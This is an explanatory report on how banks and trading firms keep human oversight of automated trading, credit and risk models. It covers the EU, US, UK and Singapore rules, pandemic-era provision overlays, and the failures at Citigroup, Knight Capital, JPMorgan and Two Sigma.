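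Under the European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, a person chosen by senior management must authorise every new trading algorithm and every substantial change to an existing one. The firm must also limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that number, the system switches it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

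While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds. In the example, the faulty program could buy $50 million of shares in that time, so an alert can't replace an automatic limit. The firm must also have a "kill" function that cancels all its unfilled orders at once, and its compliance staff must be able to contact the people who can use it.

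The standards also let a firm override its own limits and send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it. This process is much stricter than the one most loan overrides in lenders' records went through.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires the people who design, substantially change or supervise trading algorithms at its member firms to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. Both sets of rules allow humans to be "on the loop", supervising automated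 trading, rather than "in the loop", approving each order.

Stopping a trading program partway through its trades can leave a firm exposed to losses. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If a trader cancels all orders between the two steps, the firm keeps the shares without the protection, and a 2% fall costs it $1 million. The trader needs a plan for the remaining positions, and the authority to stop the program without worrying that she will lose her bonus over a false alarm. Firms have lost hundreds of millions of dollars when nobody stopped a faulty program quickly enough.

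### Similar models in a sell-off

A risk limit that protects one firm can harm the market if many firms have the same limit. Suppose 20 funds use similar risk models, and each sells $100 million of shares when the market falls by 5%. If every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%, their sales lower prices by another 2%, which may trigger other funds' limits. If the funds had used different models, some would have kept their shares and others might have bought more.

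In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. On this view, people who reach their own conclusions can dampen a sell-off. For example, a manager who learns that prices are falling because one large fund has to sell, and not because of bad news about companies, has a reason to buy.

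The opposite view is that people are more likely than models to panic. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat a trading experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Each trader received some private information and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own information than the professionals had, and followed the crowd less. However, the models could also herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit.

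The two positions concern different kinds of similarity. In the experiment, each trader received separate information, so models that ignored the crowd made different decisions. In a real market, a hundred funds might give the same news to the same language model, and they could then all sell at once without copying one another. The experiment is good evidence that language models are less prone to herding by copying the crowd, but it did not test herding caused by shared models and information, which is what worries the Bank of England.

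Human managers also do not always act differently from machines. Harvey and colleagues found that the average returns of discretionary and systematic funds in the same field were strongly correlated, at 0.6 to 0.9. Some of this correlation reflects shared exposure to the stock market, but it still means that both types often lose money at the same time. A manager who has to sell because of a risk limit or client withdrawals will push prices down further, whatever she thinks the shares are worth.

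Human intervention can also remove buyers. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some of these firms then traded less or withdrew, which was sensible for each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. The fall in the main share-index future ended after the Chicago exchange's own system stopped trading in it for five seconds.

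A market-wide pause prevents some firms from leaving while others keep selling. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. That gives people time to find out what happened, but they can only support prices afterwards if they have money available and their firms allow them to buy.

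## What bank supervisors ask of human judgement and what their reviews found

Trading rules specify who may approve an algorithm, who must watch it and how quickly an alert must reach them. Bank supervisors are usually less specific about credit models. They expect a bank to assign several experts to each important model, then send examiners to see whether the arrangement works. Examiners can read override logs, validation reports and committee minutes that outside researchers rarely see, but they publish little of what they read. They mostly check a bank's procedures rather than whether its experts were right.

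### Four jobs around one model

Suppose the bakery's bank replaces its points table with boosted trees. A developer chooses the data and the method. Credit officers use the model, and after a few months they notice that garden centres get worse PDs every January. A validator traces the problem to a variable that records each firm's cash on 31 December. He recommends a 12-month average instead. A year later, an internal auditor finds that the developer accepted the recommendation but never acted on it.

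The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies describe this division of labour in their April 2026 guidance. Users supply practical knowledge, and managers may question a model's assumptions, particularly when its results surprise them. Auditors judge whether the validators' tests were rigorous, and generally don't repeat them. The agencies say good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how the bank organises its risk department. That helps a small bank that can't afford a separate validation team, though a validator who reports to the developer's boss may find it hard to be rigorous.

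If these four people all start from the developer's report, their opinions, like those of the credit committee's members, are less useful than four independent ones. A validator adds the most by testing the model on different data or comparing it with a different model.

Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The bakery's bank might let the new model decide loans of up to $50,000 in the meantime, so the bakery's $80,000 application would go through the old process.

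### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US text on model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites industry feedback, the agencies' own experience and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

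SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, and the agencies want it from a model's development through to monitoring after launch. If a model stops performing as expected, they say possible responses include applying an overlay, adjusting the model or rebuilding it. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate its changes.

The agencies also say that when a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, comparing its output with real outcomes helps to show how good that judgement was. This is sensible but slow where defaults are rare. For the 300 hospital loans, an expert's prior produced a PD of 0.4%. If she is right, the bank should expect 1.2 defaults a year, but it would still see none in about three years out of ten. A validator would therefore need many years with few or no defaults before he could say that her estimate was too high.

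SR 26-2 does not mention overrides of single decisions, which SR 11-7 treated as evidence about the model. Under SR 11-7, banks were to examine why users overrode the model and track how the overridden cases performed. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, suggested that the model needed rebuilding. That reasoning still holds. If the credit officers keep overriding the model to approve bakeries with hospital contracts, and those bakeries keep repaying, the developer should probably add a variable for such contracts. A bank can still do this analysis, and its validators may count it as part of comparing output with outcomes, but examiners can no longer cite the main guidance to request it.

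The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, but banks generally expected examiners to hold them to it.

Two limits on the guidance's scope matter for human review. The agencies exclude simple rule-based processes from their definition of a model, so the rule that sends every application with a PD between 4% and 8% to an officer probably falls outside it, even though that rule determines which borrowers a person reviews. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many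 questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to resolve many of the concerns about agents by themselves.

### The override guidance of 1997

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that introduced the new guidance to national banks, also rescinded an older and more practical bulletin, OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), along with its appendix. The 1997 bulletin had told banks to review reports on how overrides performed, because examiners had found banks using scoring models inconsistently and overriding them too often.

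The appendix sorts overrides by their reason. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for some applications, such as refusing any firm less than two years old. An informational override is based on a fact the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling". The OCC expected management to know how many overrides of each type it had and to measure how well each type performed. It also wanted every bank to set a maximum override rate and to watch the rate for signs that the model was missing something important.

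Sorting overrides by type can change what a bank concludes. Suppose officers make 100 low-side overrides and nine of the borrowers default, which is above the 8% break-even rate. The bank might decide to ban overrides. If it sorts them first, it may find three defaults among 60 informational overrides (5%) and six among 40 intuitive ones (15%), which is a reason to keep the first type and restrict the second. With so few loans, the difference could still be luck. Sorting also depends on honest labels, and an officer who knows that the bank disapproves of intuitive overrides has a reason to record one as informational.

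The OCC expected a bank that relied on judgement as well as a score to confirm regularly that both were valid. The appendix also recommended keeping a log of events that might affect lending, such as a new marketing campaign or a change in the cut-off. Many banks did not keep one. Without a log, a validator who sees overridden loans go bad can't tell whether the officers chose poorly or the bank had begun to attract different applicants.

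The appendix also covers a model that still ranks borrowers well but is no longer as well calibrated. If a score that used to mean 60 good accounts for every bad one now means only 30, the developer may still declare the model valid. The OCC let management decide whether to replace the model, and management had to weigh the losses against the cost of a new model and the amount of business it wanted.

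Other documents still contain some of this material. The FDIC's 2024 text for examiners has nearly the same line about tracking overrides, and the OCC's fair-lending handbook has an appendix on overrides of underwriting and pricing policies. The withdrawal mainly removed detail, so a validator who wants a simple way to classify overrides will find more help in the withdrawn text than in the guidance that replaced it.

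### The OCC's test of a meaningful review

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which gives examiners a framework for reviewing generative AI and agents, the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. The agency calls these systems "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of such a system.

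The OCC asks examiners to look beyond a reviewer's job title, whether that person is in the loop or on it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists what a reviewer must have: the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate the system's action and to reject, change or stop it. A process that involves little more than clicking a button may not count as review.

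An examiner could check capacity with simple arithmetic. If a language model drafts 120 credit memos a day and one officer approves them all in a seven-hour shift, she has three and a half minutes for each. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, she could properly review only 28 and would be approving the other 92 without a proper review. A second article in the National Law Review makes the same point about high volumes, and adds that a person monitoring an agent may have too little time to intervene.

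The other conditions need different checks. To check information, an examiner could ask whether the officer sees the bakery's accounts or only the model's summary of them. To check authority, he could see whether a manager reversed any of her refusals. Expertise is harder to check, because the fraud analysts in the laboratory tests had plenty of experience and still became more confident when given explanations, without making better decisions. A reviewer can therefore satisfy every condition on the OCC's list and add nothing. A more direct check is to slip old cases with known outcomes into the officer's queue and count the errors she catches.

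The OCC wants stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, whatever the technology. It says a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four tiers that examiners can use to sort systems.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, partly or wholly by itself; hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
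| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, handling money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; human in the loop is mandatory | Summarising documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | No customer data and no direct action | General staff questions |

Banks have an incentive to overstate their reviewers' role, because the table puts a system that supports a person in a lower tier than one that decides. The memo-writing model looks like Tier 3, but if the officer approves 92 of its 120 memos without reading them, it is closer to a system that makes credit decisions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) advises banks to check that their reviewers can find errors and intervene in practice, since naming a reviewer may not be enough.

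Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Two days before the framework appeared, the OCC and the FDIC had raised the standard for a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal demand that a bank fix a problem. The examiner now needs an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. If a reviewer approves memos without checking them properly, an examiner might not be able to make such a demand until the loans go bad.

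Supporters of the change can argue that examiners used to take up banks' time with paperwork that had little to do with losses. Opponents can reply that weak review is cheapest to fix before it leads to losses. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the agencies to withdraw recent limits on examiners' powers, which in her view leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

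The Financial Stability Board asked in its 2026 consultation for oversight that is meaningful rather than nominal. Shankar S objected in a response that a menu of good practices cannot prevent nominal oversight without a threshold. The OCC's framework is open to the same criticism, because it lists the qualities of a good reviewer but doesn't specify how much time per case, or how many caught errors, would be enough.

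In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In May the law firm Orrick (2026) described the request as planned, and in June so did CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies do not seem to have published it by late November. FedScoop describes a different request, which came from the FDIC alone and concerns examinations of banks' IT. Meanwhile, examiners have been questioning banks directly, and their questions include whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

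State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their umbrella group published its own AI framework for examiners in September 2026.

### Europe puts overrides into law

The European Union is much stricter about overrides because they can change how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that a bank must use to fund part of its lending, and it absorbs losses. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank with its supervisor's permission can use its own PDs to calculate the amount. A lower PD means less capital, so supervisors have good reason to ask who changed it. An officer who moves the bakery from 5% to 3% makes the loan cheaper for the bank as well as for the owner.

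Article 172 of the regulation requires these banks to set out in advance when a person may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve the override. The bank must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed. The analysis has to cover each responsible person separately.

Article 174 requires a bank that assigns ratings with a statistical model to add human judgement and oversight. The reviewers must consider relevant information that the model leaves out, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. The rule about omitted information is close to what the theory of combining forecasts recommends, since an officer who only rereads the model's inputs has little to add.

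The most ambitious requirement is to judge each person separately, and small samples limit what this can achieve. Suppose an officer makes 30 overrides in a year and her borrowers have a true default rate of 7%. There is about a one in nine chance that none of them defaults, while an equally skilled colleague could have five defaults and look much worse. A bank would need to follow each officer for many years or settle for spotting only the extreme cases.

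The EBA's 2017 guidelines, which apply to these banks, add a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each model. A bank with many overrides should improve the model. This limit can backfire if officers near it start changing the inputs instead, as in the café's revised sales forecast. The EBA counts changed inputs as overrides, so in principle officers can't avoid the limit this way.

In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, revised its guide to internal models and added a section on machine learning. The ECB expects machine-learning models to be explainable enough for the people who rely on them and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. On the Lending Club data, a readable model with ten variables matched boosted trees with 87, so the boosted trees would have failed the second condition. The EU's AI Act and data-protection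 law add duties that protect loan applicants rather than the bank.

### Britain and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model-risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one. It includes methods whose inputs are expert judgements and whose outputs are qualitative, such as a committee's structured grading of a borrower's management. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that don't count as models. A British bank would therefore have more reason to test the rule that decides which files reach an officer.

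SS1/23 sets the most extensive expectations for overlays. The PRA groups overlays, overrides and other changes to a model's output as post-model adjustments, and expects a bank to handle them consistently across its business. The bank should document each adjustment, have someone independent review the important ones, and have a plan to fix the weakness that made the adjustment necessary. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement.

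| | United States: SR 26-2 | EU: Capital Requirements Regulation | UK: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance that supervisors won't enforce | Law for banks that use their own models for capital | Supervisory expectations for banks that use their own models for capital |
| Overrides | Not mentioned | Record each one, name the person and analyse later performance | Part of post-model adjustments |
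| Rule-based methods | Outside the definition of a model | Covered if they assign ratings mechanically | Banks should consider similar controls |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions, including insurers and fund managers. Under the draft, a firm would list its AI systems and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls, including human oversight. Rating reliance separately is useful because two banks might use the same scoring model but rely on it to different degrees. If officers at one bank follow the model in 99% of cases, that bank depends on it almost as much as if nobody reviewed the cases.

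### What inspections found

The largest published inspection of bank models is the ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ended in 2021. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB let the banks keep using the models, often with conditions. Its decisions raised the risk-weighted assets under the reviewed models, which determine capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, that is about €22 billion of extra capital.

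These models already had developers, users, validators and auditors, and supervisors had approved them. The review is therefore strong evidence that having all four roles doesn't ensure that anyone finds the faults or gets them fixed. It is weaker evidence that the models misjudged risk, because a shortcoming is a departure from the rules, which might be a missing document or a PD that was too low. The extra capital shows that the ECB thought the estimates were not cautious enough, but it didn't publish how the models' PDs before and after the review compared with later defaults.

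The experts who were supposed to challenge the models worked for the banks that wanted lower capital requirements. This incentive problem resembles that of the loan officers paid by volume. Outside inspection is one remedy, but supervisors have incentives too, because one who approves a model that later fails will face more criticism than one who asks for too much capital.

In a thematic review published in December 2024, MAS examined how a smaller, selected group of banks managed the risks of AI. Some already rated their systems by impact, complexity and reliance, and treated human review as lowering the risk. Generative AI was at an early stage and mostly assisted staff instead of dealing with customers, and banks relied on a person to check its output. Given what laboratory experiments found about automation bias, it seems premature to lower a system's risk rating for human review unless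 the bank has tested what the reviewer catches.

The MAS review described good practices but did not publish failure rates, so it can't show how common failures were. It also dates from mid-2024, before banks had much experience with agents. The practices have since become a template for the draft guidelines, which is reasonable, but nobody has shown that banks that followed the practices made better decisions.

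Supervisors in the euro area could pool records from dozens of banks to test whether analysts' upgrades and downgrades improve the ranking of borrowers. Article 172 obliges every bank with its own capital models to analyse how overridden loans performed, and the ECB's standard annual validation returns include statistics on overrides. These records would avoid part of the selection problem, as the central banks' records of revised company ratings do. The ECB has not published a pooled analysis of these records.

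### Why banks corrected their models in 2020

The largest recent case of experts overruling credit models came during the pandemic and concerned provisions, the amounts a bank sets aside for losses it expects on loans. Since 2018, the international accounting standard IFRS 9 has required banks in the EU, the UK and many other countries to estimate these losses in advance. Large US banks adopted a similar rule in 2020. To estimate the loss on a loan, a bank multiplies the probability of default (PD) by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount outstanding, using forecasts of unemployment, house prices and other conditions.

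The models relied on data from past recessions, when defaults rose with unemployment. In the US, unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April, far outside the range of most models' data. At the same time, governments paid wages and supported businesses, and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Many people lost their normal income without missing a payment.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and loses 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults. Its model adds half a percentage point to the default rate for each extra point of unemployment. When unemployment rises by 10 points, the model predicts defaults on another 5% of loans and an extra loss of $200 million. The bank's experts think government support will prevent three-quarters of this loss, so they add an overlay of minus $150 million. A few months later, the experts worry about borrowers who have postponed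 payments. These borrowers look healthy in the data because they have no payments due, so the experts add $40 million back.

Both corrections rely on information the model could not have had, so they are broken-leg cases on the scale of a whole economy. But the experts had no experience of a pandemic either. They arrived at three-quarters by reasoning about a new policy, and another committee could have defended a half or nine-tenths.

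Banks differ on what counts as an overlay rather than a change to the model, so their overlay totals are hard to compare. Lloyds Banking Group, a large British lender, added a central overlay of £400 million to its 2020 provisions to cover remaining uncertainty, without allocating it to particular loan portfolios. This was about a tenth of its charge for bad loans that year, and it came on top of smaller adjustments within individual portfolios.

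### How banks justified their overlays

As the pandemic faded, banks began using overlays for other risks. Energy prices jumped in 2022 and interest rates rose, and models trained on a decade of cheap borrowing could predict little about the effects of either. In 2024 the ECB reported on how about 50 large banks were allowing for such new risks in their provisions. It accepted overlays as a way to do so, but criticised what it called umbrella overlays, which cover several risks with one sum and don't identify the borrowers affected.

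Under IFRS 9, a bank normally provides for a loan's expected losses over the next 12 months. If the borrower's risk has risen significantly, the loan moves to "stage 2" and the bank provides for losses over its whole remaining life. For a four-year loan with a steady 1% yearly probability of default, that makes the provision nearly four times as large, even before the bank raises that probability. An overlay added to the final total moves no loans to stage 2. It increases the bank's provisions but gives credit officers no list of riskier borrowers to contact. The EBA described the same weakness in a 2023 report on how banks in the EU applied the standard.

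Drawing on the reports that auditors write for it about the largest British banks' provisions, the PRA saw heavier use of overlays after 2020. It pressed banks to judge more carefully whether they had covered all of their models' weaknesses. Showing that no overlay has been forgotten is much harder for a bank than explaining the ones it has made, because a missing overlay leaves no document to review.

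The supervisors mostly criticised banks' reasoning and records. They wanted to know which risk an overlay covered, how the bank had decided its size and when the bank would remove it. Those are fair questions to ask before losses occur, but a bank can satisfy them with a well-documented overlay that is twice as large as it should be.

### Whether the losses came

In 2020 Britain's four largest domestic and international lenders set aside large sums for bad loans, and the next year each reversed part of its provision.

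| Bank | Charge in 2020 | Net release in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | $8.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Barclays | £4.8 billion | £0.7 billion |
| Lloyds | £4.2 billion | £1.2 billion |
| NatWest | £3.2 billion | £1.3 billion |

US banks followed the same pattern, setting aside roughly $130 billion in provisions in 2020 and releasing a net amount of roughly $30 billion in 2021. Most of the losses they had expected did not occur.

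These figures cover total provisions, not just the overlays. Models fed with gloomy forecasts produced much of the excess, and some overlays reduced it, as in the example of government support. But the record suggests that experts as a group did not lower the models' estimates enough. Lloyds still held its £400 million central overlay at the end of 2021, after its total provisions had fallen during the year.

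This evidence alone does not show that the judgement was bad. Suppose a committee in late 2020 saw a 30% chance of a new wave that would cost the bank $1 billion and a 70% chance of losing only $100 million. The right provision was $370 million. If the better outcome followed, the bank would release $270 million a year later even though the committee's odds had been exactly right. Thousands of banks also faced the same pandemic and the same government support, so their results are closer to one observation than to thousands.

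Overlays also give managers discretion over profits. Managers can add to provisions in a year when investors already expect bad news and release them when they want a better result. Large charges followed by releases are as consistent with this explanation as with honest caution, and a reader can't tell from the totals which is right.

Comparing portfolios can work better, because they all face the same economy. Suppose a bank expects losses of $20 million in each of three portfolios and adds $60 million in overlays. It could have aimed the overlays at the riskiest borrowers or spread them evenly. The table is in millions of dollars.

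| Portfolio | Model's forecast | Targeted overlay | Umbrella overlay | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 20 | +30 | +20 | 45 |
| Shops | 20 | +20 | +20 | 15 |
| Hauliers | 20 | +10 | +20 | 25 |

The model alone missed by a total of $35 million across the three portfolios. The targeted overlay left the total error unchanged because it improved the restaurant forecast but worsened the one for shops. The umbrella overlay raised the error to $45 million. The experts knew that restaurants were in the most trouble, but they added too much everywhere. Keeping their ranking and halving their amounts would have cut the total error to $25 million.

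A bank can run this test only if, when it makes each overlay, it records the portfolio, the amount, the reason and the date by which the losses should appear. Supervisors already ask for most of those details. The ECB and the Bank of England could run the same test on hundreds of overlays from different banks and years, but neither has published such a test.

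## Incidents in which the human check failed

Regulators seldom publish the details of a single decision, but they often do after a failure that leads to a fine. These documents can show what was on a person's screen, which buttons they could press and how much time they had. Four such failures between 2012 and 2023 cost from $48 million to nearly $6 billion each. People had minutes to act in two of them and months in the other two.

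### 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the company. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the incident almost minute by minute.

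The trader checked the order's size. One field on the screen normally showed the order's value, but an outside price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them. The displayed figure was the mistaken input with a minus sign in front, so it could not have exposed the mistake. A bank has the same problem if it checks the income on a loan application against a figure copied from that application.

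At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screenfuls to read the rest. Most of the warnings came from soft limits, which a trader may override, and the trader dismissed them all with one click on "Override soft warnings". The other button was "Cancel all". The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only a message that the value could not be found, because the price feed was missing.

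Some warnings came from hard limits, which a trader can't override. These limits removed $248 billion of the order. A final box then showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Selling began at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both boxes in at most 40 seconds.

The number of warnings explains the trader's first click better than the second, because the final box contained one correct total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. By then the trader had nominally confirmed the order's size and probably expected nothing new.

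Habit may also have contributed. A trader who sees many harmless warnings may stop reading them carefully, just as a loan officer may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes serious mistakes.

A hard limit on an order's total value avoids this problem because it can be very loose. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That was about 69 times the sale the trader intended, so the limit would rarely have interrupted normal work. It was also less than 1% of the sale the trader entered. The bank added the same limit for the European desk 11 days after the incident.

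### The person who caught it

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to spot faulty orders while the orders were being traded. The first was on leave that morning, and the desk covering for it normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each and did not pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out why European shares were falling. The second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the incident ended, and followed up four hours later.

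The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while using another screen, which tracked the desk's market exposure, to check that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade. The trader expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the fines came to about £62 million.

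This human check worked, though late. The exposure screen drew on the desk's positions, not on what the trader had typed, so it gave the trader independent information that the order form lacked. The automatic controls stopped more of the order than the trader did. Hard limits, rejected orders and suspensions blocked about 94% of the $444 billion, and the trading algorithm spread the rest over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error.

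Citigroup had seen a smaller version of the problem in May 2018. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff on the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but saw the rejected sale only after the market had closed. The bank lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system had not linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts one after another. According to the PRA, the bank recognised at the time that it should rank the alerts.

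### Forty-five minutes without a rule for stopping

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, updated its order-routing software in July 2012. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and the eighth server kept code for a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the switch that had once turned on this function, so certain orders activated it on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but an untested change in 2005 had disabled the count it needed to do so.

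The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that on 1 August the software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before it cost the firm any money. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the retired function. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Unlike Citigroup's 711 warnings, these emails were few enough that one person could have handled them if that had been their job.

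When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so they had to know it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, and the account collected positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to trace. The limit wasn't connected to the router. At that morning's average pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second.

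The technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Few employees could have had recent experience with that function, because the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier. Bainbridge had warned about this loss of skill.

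Knight's staff could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, a technician who shut down a router carrying at least 1% of US share trading would have been taking a large personal risk. Time was short, but 45 minutes could have been ample if Knight had agreed on a rule in advance.

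Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million. It was the agency's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### A risk model that gave the traders a better answer

JPMorgan's chief investment office lost nearly $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Nobody there had to make decisions within minutes, and the bank had a group that reviewed models, a committee that approved them, risk managers inside the office and a separate team that checked the traders' prices.

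JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office measured its risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 its VaR was above the limit, and the office was keen to introduce a new model that its own staff had developed. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the switch cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The traders could therefore keep positions that they would have had to reduce under the old model.

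Part of the new figure came from an arithmetic mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, when the right answer was 10/105, or 9.5%. Every movement looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio seem safer.

A reviewer who recalculated a few rows by hand might have found this error. According to the finance magazine CFO, the bank's investigation found that the review group had called the spreadsheet calculation "error prone". The bank used the model anyway and never automated the calculation. Its investigators also saw some evidence that the reviewers rushed because the office was pressing them for approval.

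The people who ran the model and oversaw its use had little independence. The employee who ran it reported to the person who had created it. Some risk managers told the investigators that they didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office, and the office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. The SEC found that the team checking the traders' prices was also ineffective, which was one reason the bank did not detect and report all of its first-quarter losses.

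These reviewers lacked the authority that effective challenge requires. They could describe a fault but could not block the model until someone fixed it, so more time or a clearer screen would not have helped them much. The lower VaR also suited everyone whose results depended on the positions. If an error had doubled the VaR, the traders would probably have complained to the reviewers the same day, so the errors that go uncorrected in such an office will tend to be those that understate risk.

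### Models that changed after approval

Two Sigma, a US investment firm, makes many of its decisions using models that forecast securities prices. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, a modeller at the firm, secretly altered at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but after his changes, according to the complaint, they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

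These are allegations, and Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025. The criminal charge is that he made the models appear more profitable to raise his own pay by millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025).

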